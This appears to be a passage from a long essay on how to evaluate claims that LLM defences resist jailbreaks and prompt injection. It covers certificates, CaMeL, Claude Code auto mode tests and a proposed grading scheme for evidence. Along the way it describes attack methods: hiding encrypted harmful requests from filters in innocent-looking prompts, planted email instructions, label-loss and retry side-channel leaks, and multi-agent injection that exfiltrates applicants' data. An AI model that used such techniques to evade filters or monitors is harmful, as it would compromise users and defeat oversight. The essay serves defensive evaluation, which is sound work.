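Better mathematics would not help much with short requests, because whether they are harmful depends on a few words. If someone changes "poison" to "feed" in "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", the request becomes harmless, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. Chen and colleagues examined the 50 requests by hand and estimated that even a perfect detector could keep the same classification for only 2.12 changed tokens on average. The certificate for GPT-4o is already close to that limit.

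An attacker can reword an entire request without changing its meaning, which puts the new version far outside the certified distance. Distance is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing, since changing one word can reverse the meaning, whereas two images a small distance apart at least show the same thing. The limit makes even less sense for prompt injection, where the attacker often writes the entire web page.

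Some certificates for text also rest on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two kinds of jailbreak and found that their success rates declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper proposes a weaker assumption that allows altered jailbreaks a small chance of working. This is more realistic, but someone has to estimate that chance from known attacks, so the estimate could be wrong for a new kind of jailbreak.

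Published results can also mix proved claims with measured ones. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, combined a certificate with extra training and cut the success rate of gradient attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their proof covers changes within a set number of tokens, but the 1.2% is a test result that a better attack could raise.

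### A proof that some filters cannot exist

Proofs can refute claims as well as support them, including some that no observation could refute. Suppose a company says that for any model, it can build a fast filter that catches the prompts that make the model do harm. Breaking any particular filter would not refute this claim, just as a successful injection would not refute "we can patch any injection".

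*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that the company is wrong, given certain assumptions. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's solution is the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, so it decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that has to be much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

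The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in. It also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues build one for the purpose and admit that it is contrived. They have therefore refuted the claim about every model, but they have not shown that any filter on sale today must fail.

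They prove a similar result for filters that read the model's output, even if the filter has more time than the model. For this proof, they also choose to define harmful output as text with a harmful message locked inside it. The result is consistent with the test by Deep and colleagues, where an output filter held, because that filter only had to recognise a known text.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with filters outside it, which is more than their theorems prove. They point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial at first and then turned up in practice. In 2016 someone exploited such a weakness to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. This is a good warning for anyone who filters a model that somebody else trained and may have tampered with, but it is weaker evidence about a model that nobody built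 to decode hidden puzzles.

### Planning before reading

Filters and certificates both try to stop the model from being fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead presents CaMeL, a system designed to limit the harm a fooled model can cause. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text.

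In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) follows a simple task through the system. A user asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
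2. A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because anyone could have written it.
3. The reading model, which cannot use any tools, looks through the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a rule. The assistant may write to addresses the user already trusts, but for any other address it has to ask her first.

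The email might contain a hidden line telling assistants to forward the whole inbox to a thief. The reading model may follow this instruction, but it can only return an address, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox. The thief could instead claim that his own address is Bob's new one. The program would then try to send the reminder to the thief, but the rule would block it until the user approved the address.

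The persuasiveness of the hidden line doesn't matter in either case, because the planning model never receives it and the interpreter does not follow instructions written in English. Trying many different wordings, which can help an attacker get past a filter, therefore gains nothing here.

### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that plans before it reads cannot change its plan when it finds something unexpected. Narisetty and colleagues, who reviewed defences of this kind in June 2026, write that CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens.

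Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured a larger drop in task completion. They ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with its rules switched off and 37.5% with them on. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, such as a bill, and the rules forbid this.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Even with the rules switched off, putting every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures happened because agents committed to a plan before seeing the data, so the drop should be smaller for models that plan better.

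AgentDojo probably understates how much a defence like CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 longer tasks that all do, and puts helpful instructions in the agent's path, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed far less of its work on these tasks than on AgentDojo. A defence can look both safe and useful on AgentDojo by sticking to its first plan, which a real shopping assistant often can't do.

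### What the design proves and what it assumes

CaMeL was published without a security proof, although people often describe it as provably secure. The paper argues for the system's security from its design and calls a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work, as Garby and colleagues note.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, in which every piece of data carries a label, and proved that it has a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their untrusted data, the trusted part of the system behaves the same way in both, with the same probabilities, except that one run may fail to finish. A computer checked the proof, which applies to the actual program that runs the agent.

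Their agent was allowed one exception. Before reading anything, it may declare in its plan that a particular piece of untrusted data is acceptable for a particular use, since otherwise it could never pay a bill. In 1,296 runs under attack, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside its threat model. That exclusion is fair if the claim states it, but anyone who asks an agent to make whatever payment a file describes should know about it.

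All of this protects only the agent's actions, not the content of its summaries. Even for actions, the guarantee holds only if four other conditions are met.

These defences depend on someone correctly labelling which data to trust, and on the software keeping track of those labels. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted untrusted text into a longer sentence, CaMeL's interpreter treated the whole sentence as trusted. FIDES, a similar defence, treats any data that a developer forgets to label as trusted.

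**The rules must be complete.** A rule about email doesn't cover calendar invitations, which can also be used to send a secret to a stranger. Users have to write and update the rules, and if the system asks for approval too often, they will start approving everything.

The standard tests are weaker evidence about the rules than they seem. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan, so it would fail whatever the rules were. An attacker can also regain control through the plan. When a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions exactly, the planning model wrote a program that could use any tool the file named, and the attack worked with the rules off.

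**The code matches the design.** CaMeL's interpreter marks a value as secret if a secret caused it to change, but not if a secret caused it to stay the same. An unchanged value can therefore reveal something about a bank balance, and the interpreter will let the program pass that on. A second leak lies outside the interpreter. When a rule blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and whether the rule blocked it can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret. Enough retries could reveal all of it. An attacker who can only plant text in an email would probably find these leaks hard to use, because he does not write the program, but a proof about the code would have ruled them out.

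**The user's request is clean.** If a user pastes a stranger's text into her request, the planning model will read it as hers. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a less obvious version of the problem in a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address.

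The first two agents to handle the planted line treated it as data. But the coordinator put the summary containing the line into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as its user's request. Although every agent worked as designed, the messaging agent's planning model read the line and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then proved that the problem is general. If agents can freely pass on what they find, and any of their tools returns untrusted data, then some request will let that data change another agent's plan. Their remedy passes data between agents through a separate channel hidden from the planning models. In their tests, it stopped the few attacks that had still worked. But these were fixed attacks, and they never worked on one of the five models even without a defence. The new version still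 has the first of the two leaks because it reuses CaMeL's interpreter.

### A correct proof on a leaky processor

Operating systems provide an older example. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of nearly 9,000 lines, does exactly what its specification requires. A kernel is the program that keeps all the others on a computer apart. A later proof showed that seL4 stops one program from reading another's data.

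In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, but the data it fetched stay in a fast local memory. Another program can then infer those data by timing its own memory requests.

The seL4 proofs described a processor without speculative execution, and the seL4 team had said openly that the proofs did not cover timing leaks. The proofs therefore needed no correction, but a company that ran seL4 on an affected processor could still lose its secrets. The claim that the processor behaves as described was empirical, and an observation refuted it.

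### A short list of doubts

The history of seL4 supports Böhme's reply that such failures help narrow the gap between proofs and real systems. The original proof assumed that the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. Researchers later checked the compiled instructions directly, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted.

The same goes for the agents. Someone deciding whether to trust CaMeL can check whether the labels, rules, code and request are as they should be, instead of considering every possible wording of every attack, as they would have to with a filter. A different expert can check each part, and fixing a mistake usually stops every attack that relied on it. For example, once the interpreter is fixed so that it no longer loses labels inside longer sentences, it keeps them whatever the sentence says.

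A short list of conditions may still be incomplete, and a single condition can cover a great deal. "The user's request is clean" seemed easy to satisfy, but it became harder once two agents were connected. The strength of the reply also depends on which property was proved. A guarantee about actions may be most of what the owner of an agent that moves money wants, but it is worth very little for an assistant that summarises recipes.

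On balance, the reply seems right. Every failure described here had a specific cause that someone could find and, in most cases, fix. The failures of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly had no such cause, beyond the fact that a model can be manipulated with words.

But someone has to test these claims, and so far few people have. Narisetty and colleagues found no standard, independent test in which attackers adapt to defences like CaMeL. Their abstract overstates the gap when it says that researchers had validated all of these defences only on fixed attacks, since the paper itself mentions that Progent's designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own system and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Ma and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on ten defences, including Progent, but their attacker did not know which defence it faced and could only reword its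 injections, so it was poorly suited to finding a missing rule or a wrong label.

Narisetty and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the attacker knows the rules, tries to get his text labelled as trusted, looks for leaks through timing and error messages, and writes requests that a tired user would approve. The tester should also count how often the system asks for approval. If an agent asks about every email, it may never obey an attacker, but only because the user has to spot the attacks.

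## What happens to a claim after it is broken

A developer can still defend her claim after someone finds an attack that works. She can say, sometimes correctly, that the attacker tested an old version, had switched off the filter, or did something that was not really prompt injection.

### Which assumption to blame

Suppose a tester gets the word "Goldpot" into a soup summary and announces that version 4.2 does not resist prompt injection. He is assuming that he was running version 4.2 with its filter on, that the judge was right to count the summary as a success, and that he used only the powers and budget that the claim allows an attacker. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* gives the general form of such a test:

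$$H \;\&\; A_1 \;\&\; \cdots \;\&\; A_n \Rightarrow P$$

Here $H$ is the claim, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the assumptions, and $P$ is the prediction that the attack will fail. If the attack succeeds, the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician Willard Van Orman Quine.

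The legal case concerned Lucia de B., a Dutch nurse. The court wanted to know whether so many incidents could have happened during her shifts by chance. An expert calculated that this was very improbable, but he had to make further assumptions to calculate anything. Unless someone checked those assumptions independently, the low probability could have resulted from a wrong assumption instead of ruling out chance.

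Quine thought people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Duhem had the more practical worry that nobody can be sure of having listed all the assumptions, as *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) explains. The developer and the tester could check the version, the filter and the judge, and still overlook that the assistant remembers old conversations, including one in which the tester asked it to recommend Goldpot.

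Physicists have the same problem but still reject hypotheses. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes how they limit the problem. They test the background assumptions separately and under several conditions, sometimes before the collider existed. They also use the same background assumptions for rival hypotheses.

A tester of AI systems can do much the same. Besides checking the version, the filter and the judge, they can rerun the attack with only the filter turned off. A mistake elsewhere in the set-up will probably affect both runs, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them. The developer can still blame something else, but should have to name it so that somebody can check.

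### Changing what the words mean

If the test was sound, the developer can still save her claim by changing what it means. Imre Lakatos, whose account of counterexamples Böhme borrowed, described this move in *Proofs and Refutations*, which is mostly a conversation in an imaginary classroom. The class is discussing the theorem that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

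One pupil then suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Another pupil replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. Lakatos called this monster-barring. The pupil can do this for every new counterexample and the theorem will always survive, but it will apply to fewer and fewer solids, and nobody will have learned why it holds for them.

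Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and add the condition that step needs to the theorem. Suppose someone breaks the soup assistant with a calendar invitation. If the developer says that calendar invitations don't count as prompt injection, she is redefining the term to exclude the counterexample, which Lakatos called monster-barring. If she finds that her filter only inspects web pages and narrows the claim to web pages, her users at least learn where the protection ends.

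### The test of auto mode

All of this happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, within three weeks in August 2026. Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before most commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead of the user, and a probe scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on most plans would start in this mode from 14 August. Anthropic's reason was that users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many of them click without reading.

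To measure prompt injection, Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic did not see and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as a success if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 4% if repeating a scenario adds no information.

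Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic presents this as a strength of the test because every model in the comparison then faced unfamiliar attacks, and this does make the comparison fairer. But nobody had fitted the attacks to the models under test, so the result is little evidence of how those models would withstand an attacker who did.

The test could also show very little about what auto mode adds. With auto mode off, the same attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, or two times in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. With auto mode on, none succeeded. If auto mode made no difference, each of the two successes would have been equally likely to occur with it on or off, so there would have been a one in four chance that both occurred with it off.

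The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 successes) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the rival agent Codex with full access. With Codex's own reviewing mode switched on, the rate fell to 5.83% (42 successes). The full-access result is a positive control showing that the attacks can work, but on a model that was much easier to fool. The drop is also good evidence that OpenAI's safeguard has some effect, so a test that Anthropic commissioned supports OpenAI's safeguard better than Anthropic's own.

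Better evidence for auto mode was already in the Opus 5 system card. In its browser test, attackers broke the older Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios without the safeguards and in one with auto mode on. The success rate per attempt fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, a difference too large to be luck. However, the test used a different product, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and covered browsing instead of programming.

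### What Apollo's re-test added

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, examined the safeguard more directly in a two-week pilot. It inserted harmful behaviour into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would stop the behaviour. The agent in these records is already behaving harmfully, so its own resistance to attack cannot hide a weakness in the safeguard.

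Apollo gave Anthropic the attacks that had got through. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. In that set, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

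Anthropic also reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure combines the held-out attacks with the ones Anthropic had seen. If the held-out miss rate also started at 12%, it would have ended at nearly 8%, slightly above the overall rate. The held-out result is decent evidence that Anthropic did more than memorise the attacks it was shown. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic acted on Apollo's recommendations but gives no figures of its own.

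The classifier's 7% miss rate is consistent with zero successes in 720 attempts because the Claude models in the injection test almost never tried anything harmful, which left the classifier almost nothing to miss. Anthropic warns that the 7% comes from deliberately difficult attacks and isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, but difficult attacks are the relevant ones for anyone worried about adaptive attackers.

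### Which claims the August attack refuted

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, outside researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack for Opus 5 in auto mode and reported success rates of 60% to 80% in small samples. He says Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed and that auto mode is "not a security guarantee".

Small samples are enough to refute some claims. If an attack worked 1% of the time, it would succeed in at least three of five attempts in only about one in 100,000 sets of five. Rehberger's runs easily refute the claim that every attack on auto mode succeeds less than 1% of the time, though they are too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one.

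No later attack can refute Anthropic's report, because it describes a finished test. Many readers probably inferred from the report that a new attack would also fail. The attack does refute that inference, but Anthropic had never published that claim.

The company's main claim was that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very wide. Rehberger's attack does not refute the claim, because nobody has measured how often people reviewing each step would have stopped it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison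 (2026) accepted the comparison but asked for more independent tests of the prompt injection results.

The attack most undermined the less formal claims made by Anthropic's staff. Willison quotes Cat Wu as saying in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes a post from the same month in which Boris Cherny wrote that with all the defences together, the success rate of prompt injection "drops to ~0". Cherny's statement accurately summarised the tests in the system card, but it was wrong as a prediction about anyone who might attack Claude Code, unless Rehberger's attack was not prompt injection.

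Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first described the attack as one on Anthropic's defences against prompt injection. Three days later he added that a reader had objected that it wasn't prompt injection, because the model never obeyed any planted instructions, and that the reader was right. This is not monster-barring (redefining a term to exclude a counterexample), since the definition is older than the attack and neither of them was defending Anthropic. But if the definition is correct, a claim about prompt injection covers fewer attacks than users probably assumed, though they would mind losing their files about as much either way.

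Anthropic had never claimed that auto mode guarantees security. When it launched the feature in March, it wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the feature reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and recommended using it in isolated environments. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In the August announcement, it again warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review important changes themselves. The reported reply to Rehberger was therefore consistent with what the company had published.

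These warnings are honest but almost impossible to refute. "Some risk remains" is true whether a purpose-built attack succeeds once in a million attempts or four times in five. A programmer deciding whether to leave the agent running overnight needs to know which rate is closer to the truth, and the most prominent figure she had for prompt injection was zero. Anthropic could have helped her by adding that no one in the test had tried to break auto mode itself.

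### When a revised claim is honest

A developer whose claim has been broken should be free to make a new one. The revision is honest only if she states what would refute it and it rules out something nobody has tested yet. Otherwise she can fit the new claim to the results she already has.

Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were no more planets. He calculated where another one would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Newton's theory eventually had to be replaced. Both of Le Verrier's revisions were honest because he told other astronomers where to look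 for the planet he proposed.

Lakatos's general rule, as *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarises it, is that scientists should count a hypothesis as falsified once they have another that fits the evidence and has more empirical content, meaning that it rules out more. Rejecting a hypothesis is then a collective decision by researchers, not a logical deduction.

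Suppose an attacker has beaten version 4.2 of the soup assistant with white text on a white background, and the developer has repaired it. She could claim that version 4.3 resists prompt injection "except in unusual formatting", but then she could call the next successful attack unusual too. She could claim that version 4.3 ignores the page that beat version 4.2. That is easy to check, but she has presumably checked it already, so she risks nothing by claiming it. Or she could claim that version 4.3 ignores planted recommendations in any colour, size or position on the page, and say she will withdraw the claim if testers using pages she has never seen get "Goldpot" into more than 1% of summaries. This last claim explains the old failure and makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

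Lakatos's rule is too strict for security in one respect. Sometimes a break shows that the old claim was far too broad, and the developer should claim less. She can do that honestly if she openly says she is narrowing the claim and the new claim still covers attacks that nobody has tried.

Apollo's re-test meets the standard reasonably well. Auto mode could easily have kept missing the same share of the held-out attacks, which would have made Anthropic's repair look worthless. After Rehberger's report, by contrast, there was no new claim to assess. The Next Web found on 1 September that Anthropic had not publicly addressed the finding, and a reply that the product works as designed contains no prediction about the next attack.

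### Patches and new versions

A patch settles the dispute over one attack, but it also changes the system, so every earlier result describes the system before the patch. The zero comes from Trajectory Labs' test of version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, which is older than any version that started in auto mode by default. Auto mode became the built-in default on Macs and Linux computers only with version 2.1.228.

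The safeguards have changed materially since then. Anthropic's documentation from late November lists actions that the classifier blocks only from version 2.1.257 or 2.1.261 onwards. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now normally runs on Sonnet 5. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers review the agent's actions instead, a change the company is introducing gradually. Two people with the same version number may therefore have different safeguards, so a tester who wants to rule out the version as an explanation has to record much more than that number.

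Most of these changes probably make Claude Code harder to attack, but some could make it easier. According to the blogger cozypet, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was less robust against prompt injection than Opus 4.7. Models released close together can also differ widely. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5. A claim about "GPT-5.6" is too vague unless it names the variant. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against the Sol variant and 43.9% of the time against Luna.

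When two tests give different results, people can also attribute the difference to the versions tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier auto mode, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, partly because the classifier did not review file edits. But the test's scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised, and Anthropic had already explained that edits inside a project skip the classifier. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and neither was measured on the current product.

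Successful attacks go out of date as well. If Rehberger's attack fails against the current version of Claude Code, it no longer shows that the product is vulnerable. But its failure is only weak evidence that the product is now safe, because the attack was not adapted to the new version. A developer should still keep every attack that ever worked and run it against each release, since this takes little effort and catches updates that undo earlier repairs.

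The harder tests take too long to repeat for every release. Apollo suggests that developers start a new round of attacks whenever they release a new version of the safeguard, or when the models behind it become more dangerous. But Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.205 to at least 2.1.302 in about 130 days, and no one can run a two-week trial for each of those releases. The developer has to decide which changes are big enough to need a new trial. If she decides only after seeing who has broken the latest version, she can again excuse any failure, so she should publish her rule for deciding along with the claim.

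## A standard of evidence for robustness claims

There is no agreed standard for what a developer should publish along with a robustness claim. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them. But researchers and public bodies have given advice that covers much of what a standard would need.

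### What researchers recommend

Carlini and colleagues included a checklist of common mistakes in their 2019 guide to testing image classifiers. Several items check the attack itself. The attack should succeed more often when the attacker is allowed to change the picture more. If doubling the number of steps also raises the success rate, the tester stopped the attack too early. Another item asks designers to release their code and trained models. According to the guide, researchers who re-tested a group of defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

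The guide also has a rule for attackers. If a designer claims robustness only to changes below a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to judge a defence solely by whether it satisfies the checklist. They think some useless defences would satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

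After breaking twelve defences in 2025, Nasr and colleagues recommended that companies have people attack their systems and tell those people how the defences work. They recommended that academics spend some time attacking their own defences by hand, since the inventor of a defence is often well placed to find its weaknesses, and make it easy for outsiders to try. Even then, an experiment can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

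This is good advice, but it doesn't specify how hard is hard enough. Neither set of recommendations requires the designer to decide beforehand which result would make her withdraw her claim.

### What public bodies ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or at least check it.

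The AI Security Institute sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards. In the last step, the developer justifies in writing the claim that the safeguards meet their requirements, and the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a worked example. None of the five steps, as the institute summarises them, requires the developer to say what would show that the justification was wrong. The institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. If this is taken literally, one successful attack would show that the developer had not met it, and few developers would accept that.

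*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes attacks and defences. It says that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it, but that many published tests are not rigorous because this is slow and difficult. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can't get her limit on successful attacks from them. In January 2026, CAISI, the American centre for AI testing, was still collecting suggestions on how to measure the security of agents (Federal Register, 2026).

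The EU legally requires some AI systems to be robust, but the requirement is vague. Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must also be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses to change what they do.

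An applicant who hides instructions in her CV would probably count as an unauthorised third party. A user who jailbreaks a system is a less clear case, because he may be authorised to use it. The article does not name prompt injection, but its list of attacks includes inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

The article sets no attack budget and no maximum success rate. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Developers of those models can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the code promises to behave in certain ways, but its signature is not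 evidence that any particular attack will fail.

Article 15 does not apply yet. Its start was postponed to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

### Four grades of evidence

The rest of this section is a proposal. It borrows heavily from the guidance just described, but no regulator, institute or company has adopted it.

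In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which show how far outsiders can trust an audit of an AI company. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. The grades below instead show how hard somebody has tried to refute one particular claim.

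| Grade | Evidence | What the developer may write | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system survived static attacks | "At most 1% of the attacks on list L work against version 4.3." | Someone reruns the list and clearly more than 1% work |
| 2 | It survived adaptive attacks by its developers, who also broke a system known to be breakable | "Attack methods M, fitted to version 4.3 within budget B, work on at most 1% of pages." | Someone fits those methods better, within the budget, and exceeds 1% |
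| 3 | It survived independent attackers who knew the defence and were paid to break it | "Nobody with access X and budget B can succeed on more than 1% of pages." | Anyone within those limits exceeds 1%, by any method |
| 4 | The developer has a proof and has tested each of its assumptions | "No planted text can make the assistant email an address the user has not approved, provided that assumptions 1 to 5 hold." | The assistant sends one such email while all five hold |

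Grades apply to claims, not products, so the same assistant could have grade 4 for a claim about what it emails and grade 1 for a claim about what it writes in summaries. A higher grade doesn't help if the claim is about the wrong thing.

The grade 1 sentence suits a defence like the training method that Dhouib and colleagues developed, because their threat model covers only static attacks. It gives users little assurance. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks, and no other evidence, were often among the easiest to break. But grade 1 requires few resources, so a two-person company can honestly claim it.

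Grade 2 depends on the positive control. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, the defence that blocks actions its rules don't allow, on three groups of tasks. In the office group, the standard attack never worked even without Progent, so its failure with Progent was no evidence for the defence. They also ran their new, adaptive attack only with Progent switched on, so they don't know whether it would have worked on the unprotected agent. They did word the result carefully, explaining that "the defense held" means only that it held against this test.

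For grade 3, the attackers need the design of the defence. A company that wants to keep the design secret can still get a fair test. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a nondisclosure agreement. A company that won't show its filter even to testers it has hired can still claim grade 1 or 2, but outsiders won't know how much of the filter's success depends on secrecy.

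The company usually pays for the test, which gives the testers a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Paying attackers a bonus for each success would also help, because they would lose money by not trying hard to break the system.

Some people will object that all this produces working attacks. Nasr and colleagues considered the same objection to their own paper and decided that silence would be more dangerous, since developers would keep releasing defences that only seem robust. Their argument is convincing for publishing methods and success rates, but weaker for publishing the exact text of an attack that still works. A developer can publish how often each kind of attack succeeded and leave the texts with the testers until she has fixed the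 weakness. If she can't fix it, the texts may stay private for a long time, and readers will have to trust the testers' account of them.

Few claims will reach grade 4. Vassilev and colleagues note that formal proofs cost so much that, in fields such as avionics, people mostly use them where regulations require it. The tests of a proof's assumptions need grades too. For example, the assumption that the software never loses track of which data are untrusted might have only grade 2 evidence, and the developer should say so next to the proof. If someone shows that an assumption is false, the developer has to withdraw the claim about the product.

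### Registering a claim before the test

Medical researchers commonly register a trial before it begins, so that readers can see whether they later changed the question. AI developers could do the same with robustness claims. Before any attack starts, they would give a registry the claim, the system version, the rules and budget for the attack, and the result that would make them withdraw the claim.

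Without this last item, the rest is easy to reinterpret afterwards. Narisetty and colleagues came close to including it. They explain in their protocol what it would mean if defences like Progent kept the attack success rate near zero under a strong adaptive attack, and what it would mean if the defences failed. But they attach no numbers to "near zero" or "strong", so two readers could still disagree about which had happened.

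A developer who does not want competitors to see her plans can publish a fingerprint of the form, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the code. After the test, she publishes the form itself, and readers can check that it matches the fingerprint.

A developer could still cheat by registering ten forms with different limits and revealing only the one that her product passed. The registry should therefore publish how many forms each developer has submitted and mark the ones she never followed up.

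### A completed form

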